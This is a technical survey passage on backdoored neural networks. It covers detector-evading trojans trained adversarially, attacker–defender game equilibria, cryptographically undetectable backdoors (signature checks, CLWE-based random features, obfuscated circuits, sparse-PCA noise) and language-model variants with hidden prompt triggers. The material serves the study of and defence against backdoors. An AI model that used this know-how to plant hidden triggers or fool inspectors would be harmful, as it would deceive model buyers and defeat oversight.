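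The size of the model also matters. In a round of text tasks, the linear detector did worst on question answering, where it worked better on two simpler architectures than on the more complex RoBERTa. Huster and colleagues take this as support for an earlier conjecture that a backdoor changes a model less noticeably when the model has spare capacity than when it is already at its limit. They suggest that developers could make tampering easier to detect by using models no larger than the task requires. Three architectures are weak evidence for a general rule, and few developers of language models would accept the advice.

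TrojAI's training collections also shrank as its models grew. The first image round, in 2020, supplied 1,000 training models. The language-model rounds of 2024 supplied 12 and 11, far fewer than the 50 or so that the linear method needs. Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a language model, take little enough compute to train in large numbers, so they suit this approach better than whole language models.

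### Training a backdoor against the detector

An attacker can also build a collection of models, fit a detector to it, and train the backdoored model until the detector classifies it as clean. Mazeika and colleagues studied this kind of evasion in *How Hard is Trojan Detection in DNNs?*, training "evasive trojans" to resemble clean models. The results on the 2022 challenge suggest that such a disguise depends on secrecy, since a defender with 225 labelled examples produced by the attacker's own process could still detect most of the models.

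Sahabandu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Game of Trojans*, let both sides keep adapting. Two of them had helped to create MNTD, which was their main target. Let h(z) be the probability, according to the detector, that outputs z came from a clean model. The detector adjusts its parameters to maximise

E[log(1 − h(z_T))] + E[log h(z_C)]

where z_T are outputs of backdoored models, z_C are outputs of clean ones and E is the average. The attacker adjusts the backdoored model to minimise the first term, plus the model's errors on clean inputs and its failures on triggered ones. The two took turns for 20 rounds. The table shows the results for triggers that replace part of the input.

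| Data | AUROC, ordinary backdoor | AUROC, attacker moves last | AUROC, defender moves last | Clean accuracy, ordinary and adapted | Attack success, ordinary and adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 98.4%, 98.3% | 99.8%, 99.7% |
| Pictures, 10 classes | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 61.3%, 60.1% | 100%, 100% |
| Pictures, 100 classes | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 48.3%, 44.7% | 99.9%, 94.1% |
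| Spoken commands | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 83.3%, 74.8% | 98.3%, 95.2% |

Evasion barely reduced clean accuracy on digits but lowered it by 8.5 percentage points on spoken commands, a drop that a buyer who knew the benchmark figure would notice. It also took 46 to 78 hours of computation per dataset, even though the networks were tiny by current standards.

A detector with an AUROC of 0 is still useful to a defender, because it rates every backdoored model as cleaner than every clean one and so separates the two groups. Sahabandu and colleagues treat this result as complete success for the attacker, which it is against a defender who uses the detector as built. On the digits and the ten-class pictures, the original detector gave high scores to models with ordinary backdoors and gave models with adapted backdoors lower scores than any clean model. A defender who flagged both very high and very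 low scores would have caught nearly all of either kind.

The attacker's objective explains the overshoot. At h = 0.5, where the detector favors neither answer, the first term is log 0.5, or −0.69. At h = 0.99 it is −4.6, so the attacker still gains by making the backdoored model look more typical of clean models than real clean models do. A more careful attacker would stop in the middle, where the scores of clean models lie. Sahabandu and colleagues prove that the ideal game ends there, with the outputs of clean and backdoored models following the same distribution. The AUROC would then be 0.5, but none of their experiments settled at that value.

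Sahabandu and colleagues argue that the attacker can reach this point because the backdoored network usually has many more parameters than the detector, which gives the attacker more freedom to meet all their goals at once. The result also covers only the outputs on the detector's random inputs. Two models can produce the same outputs on those inputs with different weights, and they did not test a detector that reads weights.

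They did test Neural Cleanse, STRIP and TABOR, a refinement of Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse's AUROC fell from 0.57–0.93 to 0.50–0.67 across their tests. However, they had also switched to a backdoor that makes the model label inputs from each class as the next class, as the untargeted *BadBone* attack does, and these detectors were not designed for that. They had no ordinary backdoor of that type for comparison, so the drop may have little to do with the adaptive training.

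### Payoffs and equilibrium

The results above depend heavily on which side moves last. Often neither side knows what the other has prepared, and game theory offers a way to analyse that situation. Suppose that the attacker can submit an ordinary backdoor or an adapted one, and that the defender can run the original detector or one retrained on adapted backdoors. The attacker's payoff is the chance that the model passes inspection and the trigger then works. These payoffs are invented:

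| | Original detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Adapted backdoor | 0.9 | 0.3 |

In a zero-sum game, the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains. An attacker who always adapts can count on only 0.3, because the defender will use the retrained detector. One who never adapts can count on only 0.1. If the attacker instead submits an ordinary backdoor with probability p, the expected payoff is 0.9 − 0.8p against the original detector and 0.3 + 0.2p against the retrained one. Both equal 0.42 at p = 0.6, so the attacker should use the more sophisticated attack only 40% of the time. The defender should use the original detector 20% of the time, which holds the attacker to 0.42 with either attack. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone.

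Kallas, Le Roux and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic safeguarding*, computed such equilibria from measured payoffs. Their attacker adds a faint wave pattern to training images of the digit 3, without changing any labels, so that the pattern later makes other digits look like 3s to the network. The attacker chooses how many images of 3s to poison and how strong to make the pattern, both in training and in use. The defender does not inspect the model. Instead, the defender estimates the pattern and subtracts it from incoming images, and chooses how strongly to do so. The attacker's payoff is

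u_A = ASR × 1[CDA > 0.9]

where ASR is the attack success rate and CDA the clean accuracy, both measured after the subtraction. The bracket equals 1 if accuracy is above 90% and 0 otherwise, because the defender then rejects the model. The defender's payoff is −u_A.

Kallas and colleagues found that using an attack or a defence at full strength is not always best. Putting a stronger pattern in more images makes the network learn the backdoor more reliably, but it also gives the defender a better estimate of what to subtract. Strong subtraction based on a poor estimate damages clean images. In one version of the game, the attacker chose the share of images of 3s to poison, the pattern's strength in training and its strength in use. The attacker could poison every image of a 3 and use strengths of up to 0.5, but at equilibrium poisoned only a fifth of them 85% of the time, with strengths of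 0.2 in training and 0.05 in use. The defender could also subtract at a strength of up to 0.5, but chose 0.04 or 0.06 in 72% of cases.

The attack achieved very little at these equilibria. In a simpler version, with half of the 3s poisoned, the network classified 11.5% of triggered digits as 3s after the subtraction, compared with 10.6% of ordinary ones. About a tenth of all the digits are 3s. This result reflects the simulated defender's ability to estimate the trigger from the poisoned data more than it reflects backdoors in general.

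The payoffs also do not penalize the defender for rejecting a model. With 5% of the 3s poisoned, the equilibrium attacker used the faintest possible pattern, and the defender subtracted so strongly that accuracy fell to about 81%. The defender then rejected the model and both sides scored 0, which counts as a successful defence in the game. In practice, the defender would have ruined a usable model to stop a very faint attack.

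A bi-matrix game avoids this by giving each side its own payoffs, so both can lose at once. Kallas and colleagues leave it to future work. In the invented example above, suppose the retrained detector raises more false alarms, which add 0.1 to the defender's loss each time it is used. The defender's losses with that detector rise to 0.6 and 0.4, while the attacker's payoffs stay the same. The attacker's best mix now satisfies 0.9 − 0.8p = 0.4 + 0.2p, so p falls to 0.5 and adapted backdoors become more common. The defender still uses the original detector 20% of the time, because that share depends only on the attacker's payoffs. The attacker still expects 0.42, but the defender's expected loss rises from 0.42 to 0.50.

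## Cryptographic constructions that no efficient test can detect

Experiments alone can't show that a backdoor is undetectable, because one that evades five detectors may be caught by a sixth. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) addressed all efficient tests at once, including those not yet invented. As cryptographers do when they argue that a cipher is secure, they defined exactly what a tester can see and do, then proved that any tester who detects the backdoor could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is intractable.

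In one example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications. But the firm keeps a secret key and, for a fee, tells applicants how to alter the last digits of the requested amount so that the bank approves the loan.

### The distinguishing game

In their definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. Backdoor takes the place of the honest training procedure, Train, and returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key bk. Activate uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite label:

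‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The labels are −1 and 1, and r limits how much the input may change. The change can be different for each input here, whereas in *BadNets* one yellow square worked for every picture.

Undetectability is easiest to understand as a game. A referee tosses a coin, runs either Train or Backdoor depending on the result, and hands the model to a tester, who has to say which procedure produced it. The tester knows both procedures in full and lacks only the key. Let A be the tester's algorithm, with output 1 for "backdoored". The backdoor is undetectable if

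|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

for every A whose running time is polynomial in n, a security parameter that the attacker can raise to make detection harder. The left side is the distinguishing advantage. The right side stands for any quantity that eventually shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every constant c. For example, 2^−n qualifies and 1/n^10 does not. A test that flags 5% of clean models would then flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones.

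In the black-box version of the game, the tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs. In the white-box version, the tester gets a complete description of the model, including every weight.

This definition lets the defender move last, designing a test with full knowledge of the attacker's method. In the *Game of Trojans* experiments, a detector that moved last usually recovered some of its accuracy, but it would recover none against a backdoor that meets this definition. However, the definition is relative to a particular Train, which supplies the clean reference distribution, so a backdoor that is undetectable among models trained in one way may be obvious among models trained in another.

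### A backdoor that checks a signature

The first construction works for any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update comes from them. The signer keeps a signing key secret and publishes a verification key. Anyone can check a signature with the verification key, but producing a valid one without the signing key is computationally infeasible.

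Goldwasser and colleagues treat the input as three parts: a message w, a single bit y, and a string σ that might be a signature. The backdoored model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

where h is the original model. The owner of the signing key chooses the desired output with y, signs, and writes the signature into the low-order bits of the input. For a signature of n bits, this changes at most n + 1 bits.

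A tester who can only send queries will see a difference between h̃ and h only by forging a valid signature. Any query without a valid signature gets the same output from both models, so they have the same accuracy on any test set the bank could assemble. A simpler version of the construction replaces the signature with a secret string of n bits, which certain sums over the input must match. A given input matches with probability 2^−n. With n = 128, a tester sending a billion queries a second would need around 10^22 years to find a match.

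Someone who can read the weights is in a much better position to detect the backdoor, because the network has to contain the signature verification procedure alongside the original model, and ordinary training does not produce such a component. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. They showed that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep, which might look more natural, but they could not prove that the backdoor in such a network is undetectable.

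An inspector with the weights can see that the backdoor is there, but can't find an input that triggers it without forging a signature, so no improvement to trigger inversion would help. Further training doesn't help much either. The added component's output is constant on inputs without a valid signature, so in most natural versions of the construction its weights have zero gradient and don't change. The inspector can still reject the model or remove the component.

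The signature backdoor is also non-replicable. Collecting many triggered inputs does not help anyone make a new one, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

### Random weights with a hidden direction

To survive an inspection of the weights, a backdoor can't have a separate component. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The classifier has one hidden layer:

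h(x) = sign(Σ w_i · cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)))

The inner product ⟨g_i, x⟩ multiplies each coordinate of the input by the matching weight of unit i and adds up the results. An honest trainer draws the entries of g_i from a standard normal distribution and b_i uniformly between 0 and 1. Training then sets only the outer weights w_i.

The attacker runs the same training on the same data and tampers only with the random draw. Each g_i still looks Gaussian, but its inner product with the key is always very close to a half-integer, such as 2.5 or −0.5. Adding the key to an input therefore shifts the angle in every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, and a cosine changes sign when its angle shifts by a half-turn:

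cos(2π(⟨g, x + bk⟩ + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

If every unit's output changes sign, so does their weighted sum, whatever outer weights training has produced. Suppose three units have outputs of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5, and outer weights of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1. The sum is 0.37, so the label is 1. Adding the key to the input flips the sign of all three outputs, so the sum becomes −0.37 and the label becomes −1. The model contains no code that looks for a trigger, so an inspector can't identify any part of it as the backdoor.

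An inspector who knew the key could project the weight vectors onto it and see them fall into evenly spaced bands instead of a smooth bell curve. Cryptographers call this distribution Gaussian pancakes because the vectors lie in thin parallel layers. In directions perpendicular to the key, the distribution is an ordinary Gaussian, so an inspector without the key has to find one direction among far too many to try.

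Telling the layers from a true Gaussian is a variant of the continuous learning with errors problem, or CLWE. In the basic form of the problem, a solver receives pairs (y, z) in which y is a Gaussian vector, and has to decide whether z is simply a random number between 0 and 1 or follows the rule

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

where s is a secret direction, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means that only the fractional part remains. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that an efficient solution would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is to estimate the length of the shortest step between two grid points. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers depends on these problems being hard.

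The proof of undetectability shows that an efficient test for backdoors could also distinguish Gaussian vectors from pancakes. Given a set of vectors of unknown origin, someone with such a test could use them as a network's first layer, train the outer weights in the usual way, and run the test on the result. The network would be clean if the vectors were Gaussian and backdoored if they were pancakes, so the test would identify the vectors with the same advantage with which it detects backdoors. This is impossible if the lattice problems are hard.

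The attacker can make the trigger less conspicuous by confining the key to a small part of the input. With 10,000 input coordinates, for example, the key could change only 100 of them and have a length of 20. But this weakens the guarantee, because the proof then depends on the hardness of a problem in 100 dimensions instead of 10,000.

Unlike a signature, this key is easy to steal, because anyone who obtains a triggered input and its original can subtract one from the other and use the difference on any other input. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for random networks of ReLUs, another common type of unit, based on the hardness of the sparse PCA problem.

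### What happened when somebody built it

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) shows that the first-layer backdoor can be written in ordinary scientific Python, without specialised cryptographic software. The main test used 64 input coordinates, 10 of which carried the key, and 1,200 hidden units. The backdoored model had a clean accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 68.4% for a clean model trained on the same data.

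Adding the key changed the label of 86.9% of the test inputs, though other entries for the same setting give 83% and 84%. Under the theorem, the key should change the label with near certainty. Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to a tolerance that let the inner products differ from a half-integer by up to 0.1. When they reduced it to 0.001, the key changed 99.8% to 99.9% of labels.

They then compared backdoored and clean models using six statistical checks. Three examined the first-layer weights, for instance by comparing their distribution with a Gaussian, and three compared the models' outputs on ordinary inputs. None found a significant difference at the 5% level. Nor did further comparisons in ten settings, with up to 128 input coordinates and up to 40 of them carrying the key.

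This is weak evidence of undetectability. Only one of the checks looks for unusual directions in the first-layer weights, by counting directions in which the weights vary more or less than random weights should. Goldwasser and colleagues had already explained why tests of this kind should miss the backdoor, and none of the six checks looks for a direction along which the weights fall into bands. Collins and colleagues worried that the checks might be too weak to detect anything, so they also compared two clean models and again found no difference. But two clean models come from the same distribution, so a good test shouldn't find a difference between them. The comparison shows that the checks don't raise many false alarms. Running the checks on a badly hidden backdoor would have been a better way to show that they can detect one.

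They also warn that they chose the sizes for convenience, with no evidence that these are large enough to make the lattice problems hard. A determined inspector might well find a direction hidden in 10 coordinates. The work does show that the construction functions as described and barely reduces accuracy.

Collins and colleagues add that an operator who logs inputs might notice the attacker. The key is a fixed offset, so repeated use could leave the same pattern on many otherwise unrelated inputs. The proof covers only inspection of the model, so it does not rule out detection through this kind of monitoring.

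### Reaching other networks through obfuscation

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided the trainer obfuscates the finished model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can understand its code. Indistinguishability obfuscation, a formal version of this idea, guarantees that no efficient test can distinguish the obfuscated versions of two circuits if the circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input.

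An honest trainer in this scheme converts the trained network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit, and converts it back into a network. A dishonest trainer adds a backdoor to the circuit just before obfuscating it. The altered circuit stores a number of 2λ bits and switches to the attacker's behaviour only if part of the input is a λ-bit seed that a pseudorandom generator stretches into that number.

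No efficient test can distinguish the obfuscated backdoored model from a clean one, because both are indistinguishable from a third model, in which the stored number is truly random. The backdoored model looks like the third because its stored number comes from a pseudorandom generator, whose output no efficient test can tell from random. In the third model, there are only 2^λ seeds for 2^2λ possible numbers, so the probability that any seed generates the random number is at most 2^−λ. With λ = 128, it is practically certain that no input can set off the backdoor. The altered circuit then has the same output as the clean one on every input, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. Kalavasis and colleagues add a signature check so that nobody can copy the trigger.

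The scheme by Kalavasis and colleagues relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note is still far from practical. They also object that even the honest models have to contain obfuscated circuits. Any model from this scheme, backdoored or not, would be immediately distinguishable from an ordinary trained network. Kalavasis and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that firms have good reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. But such a firm could more easily keep the weights private and sell access to the model, and a buyer who asks for the weights in order to inspect them has little reason to accept obfuscated ones.

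Kalavasis and colleagues also describe a version for language models, in which the trigger switches from an honest model to a malicious one. An attacker can hide a key in the low-order bits of a number, but text has no such bits, so they assume that the attacker has some way of hiding a code in a prompt. As an illustration, they suggest typos, with a misspelt word standing for 1 and a correct one for 0. Encoding a random 128-bit code this way would mean misspelling about 64 of 128 words, which any spelling checker could flag. Their formal definition requires that the model can recover the code, but not that the altered prompt looks normal.

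Draguns and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, had a more modest goal for language models. They built cryptographic circuits into a transformer, the standard language model architecture, so that a defender can't elicit the planted behaviour even with full access to the weights. The design resembles the signature backdoor. The circuits may be hard to spot, but they are not white-box undetectable, so someone who examines the weights carefully may still find them.

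The three constructions with proofs compare as follows, if the cryptographic assumptions hold and the tester has limited computing power.

| Construction | Clean models it resembles | Can queries reveal it? | Can the weights reveal it? | Can an observer copy the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier, as seen through queries | No | Yes | No |
| Random Fourier features | Networks with a random, untrained layer of cosine units | No | No | Yes |
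| Obfuscated classifier | Classifiers that an honest trainer has also obfuscated | No | No | No |

### Random layers and learned ones

The white-box proof for random Fourier features requires the first layer to stay exactly as the attacker drew it. In most modern networks, training starts from random weights and then adjusts all of them, which may destroy the backdoor. In the main test by Collins and colleagues, the key has a length of about 6.3, so moving a unit's weights by 0.08 in the key's direction, only about 1% of the weight vector's typical length, changes the inner product by about 0.5 and cancels the change of sign. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor can withstand further training, and Collins and colleagues did not test it.

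The attacker also has to control the random draw. A client could supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the firm used them, which would rule out this backdoor without anyone needing to detect it. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof also helps only clients who can specify the training procedure, and many clients hire a firm because they can't do that themselves.

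A defender can also treat every model as suspect. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging a model's outputs over noisy copies of an input neutralises any trigger much smaller than the noise, even one the defender hasn't detected. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

The key is a list of precise decimal numbers to add to the input, so the construction also needs inputs that still make sense after such a change. Measurements or internal representations may meet this requirement, but words do not, because a decimal number cannot be added to a word.

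### How hard the hard problems are

All of these results depend on unproven conjectures, as nearly all of cryptography does. The lattice conjecture is relatively safe because it assumes only worst-case hardness, meaning that no efficient algorithm solves every lattice problem of the relevant kind. An attacker needs average-case hardness, because the backdoor has to be hard to find for a typical random key, and Bruna and colleagues' proof derives this from the worst-case assumption.

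Most hard problems don't come with such a conversion. Kalavasis and colleagues give the example of SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. An attacker might build a formula into the model and use a satisfying assignment as the trigger. SAT is hard in the worst case, but for any particular satisfiable formula there is a trivial test that has a satisfying assignment written into it. They therefore use a pseudorandom generator, whose definition already requires that no efficient test works on a random seed.

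The results are also asymptotic. They guarantee that detection becomes infeasible as the dimension grows, but not that it is infeasible at 64 or 10,000 coordinates. Designers of encryption schemes choose key sizes by estimating how long the best known attacks would take. An attacker who wanted a dependable backdoor would need a similar estimate, which Collins and colleagues did not make.

### Clean models as a known distribution

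An honest trainer who uses random Fourier features draws the first layer from a standard normal distribution. The proof is possible because this distribution is known exactly. For a large network with learned weights, nobody can write down the distribution that honest training produces, so an attacker can't prove that a backdoored model matches it. Detectors also depend on knowing this distribution, as the linear detector's failure in round 13 of TrojAI suggested.

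The theorem therefore rules out an efficient test that works for every training procedure, but not good detectors for the networks that people actually use. In their introduction, Goldwasser and colleagues conclude more broadly that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions. Their proof supports this for any classifier if testers can only query it, but if testers have the weights, it supports this only for the random-feature networks they analysed.

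### What the key is worth

A backdoor is useful to its owner only if the key lets them do something that other people can't do without it. Bogdanov and colleagues define a backdoor's strength by comparing what the owner can achieve with what an efficient outsider can achieve without the key. A strength above 1 means that the key gives the owner extra power. They report that the CLWE backdoor has a strength below 1, meaning that an outsider can efficiently find adversarial examples that are better than the owner's. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

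Measurements by Collins and colleagues suggest how this can happen. As a control, they added a random fake key to the inputs, which changed 48.9% of the labels. They took this near-chance rate as a sign that the backdoor responds only to the real key. But an outsider who can change about half the labels with a random shift hardly needs the key. If different shifts succeed independently, at least one of five would change a given label about 97% of the time.

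The reason is the length of the key. The hardness proof requires the key to be at least 2√d long, where d is the number of coordinates that carry it, which gives 6.3 for d = 10. A random shift of that length typically changes each unit's inner product enough to take the cosine through several full cycles, so the cosine can end up almost anywhere. Even a shift of length 0.5 reduces the correlation between a unit's old and new outputs to e^(−2π² × 0.25), or about 0.007. An outsider can therefore expect to scramble the prediction with a change less than a tenth as long as the key.

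Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their backdoors need far smaller changes than natural adversarial examples do. Christ and Gunn's observation undercuts this argument for the CLWE construction. The key's owner still has some practical advantage, because the key works on the first attempt and without access to the model, which would matter to a loan applicant who can apply only once. But anyone who has the weights can test shifts in private before submitting anything, so the key adds very little for them.

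The signature backdoor does not have this weakness. If the original classifier has no adversarial examples of its own, only the owner of the signing key can change the backdoored classifier's output by slightly altering an input. But anyone who reads the weights can see the verification procedure.

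## Sparse changes to wide layers and the effect of dimension

Goldwasser and colleagues sketched a backdoor for ReLU networks that, like the Fourier-feature backdoor, needs an untrained, random first layer, but it relies on a different hard problem, sparse PCA. In May 2026 another group used the hardness of sparse PCA to hide backdoors in ordinary trained image classifiers, where the width of the modified layers limits how strong a hidden signal can be.

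### Extra variance in a secret direction

The honest network has one hidden layer. Each unit has random weights g drawn from N(0, I), the standard normal distribution in d dimensions, and outputs ReLU(⟨g, x⟩), which is ⟨g, x⟩ when positive and 0 otherwise. The network averages these outputs and compares the average with a threshold. Training sets only this threshold.

The attacker chooses a secret direction s of length 1 with only k nonzero entries, and draws the weights from

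N(0, I + θssᵀ)

The extra term raises the variance of the weights from 1 to 1 + θ along s and leaves it at 1 in every perpendicular direction. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds λs to the input, where λ sets the size of the change. This makes the weighted sums vary more across units. ReLU keeps the positive sums and replaces the negative ones with 0, so the average output rises and crosses the threshold.

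Suppose an input has length 1 and is perpendicular to s, with θ = 1 and λ = 2. Without the key, the sums have a standard deviation of 1 and the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. With the key, the sums have a variance of 1 + 2² × 2 = 9, so their standard deviation is 3 and the average output is about 1.20.

The key gives the attacker little advantage here, because the average of many random ReLUs mostly measures the length of the input. The same shift would raise the average to 0.89 in an honest network, and an outsider could reach 1.20 without the key by adding a random vector of length 2.8. The proof also requires λ to exceed 1/θ, with θ at most 1, so the attacker has to add a vector longer than the input. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to optimise the construction, which they offered to show that their approach doesn't depend on a single hard problem.

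### Finding a sparse direction

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. In sparse PCA detection, a tester receives t independent samples in d dimensions and must decide whether they come from N(0, I) or from N(0, I + θvvᵀ). The direction v has length 1 and k nonzero entries, and the tester doesn't know which entries are nonzero.

One approach is to check the variance of each coordinate separately. If the nonzero entries of v are equal in size, each is ±1/√k, so those k coordinates have a variance of 1 + θ/k and the others have a variance of 1. An estimate from t samples has a standard error of about √(2/t). Among d estimates from pure noise, the largest typically lies about √(2 log d) standard errors above 1, where log is the natural logarithm. The product of the two is 2√(log d / t). The k coordinates therefore stand out only if

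θ/k > 2√(log d / t), or θ > 2k√(log d / t)

Theoretical papers usually drop the constant and write k√(log d / t).

A tester can also compute the top eigenvalue, which is the largest variance of the samples in any direction. Even pure noise gives a large top eigenvalue when there are fewer samples than dimensions, because some direction will fit the samples well by chance. For pure noise it is close to (1 + √(d/t))², and the planted direction raises it further once θ exceeds √(d/t).

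Both tests are quick. With unlimited time, a tester could check every set of k coordinates and, in high enough dimensions, detect signals too weak for either test. But for d = 1,024 and k = 32, there are more than 10^60 such sets, too many to check.

The main reason to think that no efficient test can close this gap is the planted clique problem. In this problem, a coin toss decides whether each pair of nodes in a graph of n nodes is linked. Someone may then have chosen k nodes and linked them all to one another, and the task is to tell whether this has happened. With 10,000 nodes, the largest fully linked group that arises by chance has about 20 members. An exhaustive search would detect a planted group of 50, but the known efficient methods need about √n, or 100. Berthet and Rigollet showed in 2013 how to turn such graphs into samples for sparse PCA, with the planted nodes as the nonzero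 coordinates. An efficient test for sufficiently weak sparse directions would therefore also detect planted cliques that experts believe no efficient method can detect.

### Adding noise to a trained model

A proof of undetectability needs a known distribution of clean models, and honestly trained weights don't have one. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, created one by adding noise. Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, starts from a finished image classifier and changes only the fully connected layers at its end, where every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. Each column of such a layer's weight matrix holds the incoming weights of one unit. A modified column w becomes

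w + η + ξs

where η is Gaussian noise with variance τ² in each of the d coordinates, s is a secret sparse direction that all modified columns in the layer share, and ξ is a random number with variance σ². The clean reference model has the same noise but no sparse component, so its column is w + η. If a tester who knows w subtracts it and divides by τ, distinguishing the two models becomes sparse PCA detection. The signal strength is θ = σ²/τ², and each modified column supplies one sample.

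The theorem covers a fixed number of layers and requires θ/(k√(log d / t)) to shrink to zero in each one as the layers get wider. If sparse PCA detection is hard in this range when k is at most √d, the advantage of every polynomial-time test also shrinks to zero, even if the test can read every weight.

The reference models also have to be clean. Choudhary and colleagues assume that, on almost every input, the original model scores its chosen label at least γ above the runner-up, and that the noise moves every score by less than γ/2. The noise then can't change the chosen label on those inputs, so it can't create a backdoor. In their experiments, the reference models agreed with the originals on 97.2% to 99.97% of test images.

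This guarantee is weaker than the one for Fourier features, where the advantage shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. An advantage of 1/log d satisfies the new theorem, but it is still 0.14 for a layer of width 1,024 and 0.07 for one of width a million. Choudhary and colleagues explain that the planted clique conjecture gives no faster rate, and that sparse PCA algorithms that run faster than exponential time rule out the stronger kind of guarantee.

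The argument for several layers also has a weak step. The secret direction in one layer depends on the random numbers in the layer before it. Choudhary and colleagues argue that no efficient test can recover those numbers, but a tester might notice that two layers are related without recovering them.

### Nine classifiers and three detectors

The attack experiments used a small convolutional network (ConvNet), a larger standard network (ResNet-18), and a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on a much larger image collection. Each network was trained on three tasks: classifying everyday pictures in ten classes (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN), and traffic signs in 43 classes (GTSRB). The trigger changes each pixel by at most 24/255, or about 9% of its range. The table gives averages over ten random seeds, and its last column shows what remained after 20 passes of fine-tuning the modified layers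 on a few hundred clean images.

| Task and network | Accuracy before | Accuracy with backdoor | Attack success | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
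| SVHN, ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GTSRB, ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB, ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

On traffic signs, attack success had a standard deviation of 24 to 29 percentage points across seeds, so an attacker could easily get a backdoor that rarely works. Choudhary and colleagues suggest discarding unpromising directions before planting a backdoor. Some of the success comes from weaknesses the network had before the attack. The clean ConvNet for house numbers gave the attacker's label to 28.6% of triggered images.

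Fine-tuning restored accuracy faster than it removed the backdoor. Accuracy of the ConvNet for everyday pictures rose from 74.1% to 79.1% after one pass, while attack success stayed above 99% throughout. The recovered accuracy therefore did not mean that the model was safe.

To test detection, Choudhary and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN on ten backdoored models and ten reference models in each of the nine configurations. The average advantages were 0.14, 0.01 and 0.21, with an overall mean of 0.12. Even these low figures slightly overstate the detectors' performance, because taking the absolute value makes chance differences in either direction positive. With ten models of each kind, a detector that flagged 30% of them at random would have an average advantage of about 0.16. In total, Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of the 90 backdoored models and 31 of the 90 reference models.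 UNICORN flagged 28 and 15, which may be a weak but real signal. FeatureRE mostly flagged either every model in a configuration or none.

All three detectors try to reconstruct a trigger, and none examines the distribution of the weights, which the theorem is about. This trigger is spread thinly over the whole image, and Neural Cleanse was already known to perform poorly on triggers of that kind. The three might have done just as badly if the attacker had not tried to hide the changes to the weights. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the experiments only illustrate the theorem, which applies to every efficient detector, including those designed with full knowledge of the attack. This answers the objection only if the tested models meet the theorem's condition on θ.

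### How width changes the limit

The bound k√(log d / t) grows with the width of the layer, so a wider layer can hide a stronger signal. But it falls as the attacker modifies more columns, because each modified column gives the defender another sample. In a hidden layer, the attacker needs about k columns with a positive ξ to carry the signal to the next layer. About half of the random values of ξ are positive, so the attacker has to modify about 2k columns. In the last layer, the attacker needs to modify at most one column per class.

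The following figures come from evaluating the two formulas at k = √d, ignoring constant factors. They do not appear in any of the papers.

| Width d | k | Modified columns t | Theorem's bound, k√(log d / t) | Top-eigenvalue threshold, √(d/t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32 | 64 | 10.5 | 4 |
| 16,384 | 128 | 256 | 25 | 8 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 10 | 27 | 10 |
| 16,384 | 128 | 10 | 126 | 40 |

Making a layer 16 times as wide raises the top-eigenvalue threshold fourfold if the number of modified columns stays at ten, but only doubles it, from 4 to 8, if that number grows with k. Extra width therefore helps the attacker most when the backdoor needs few modified columns.

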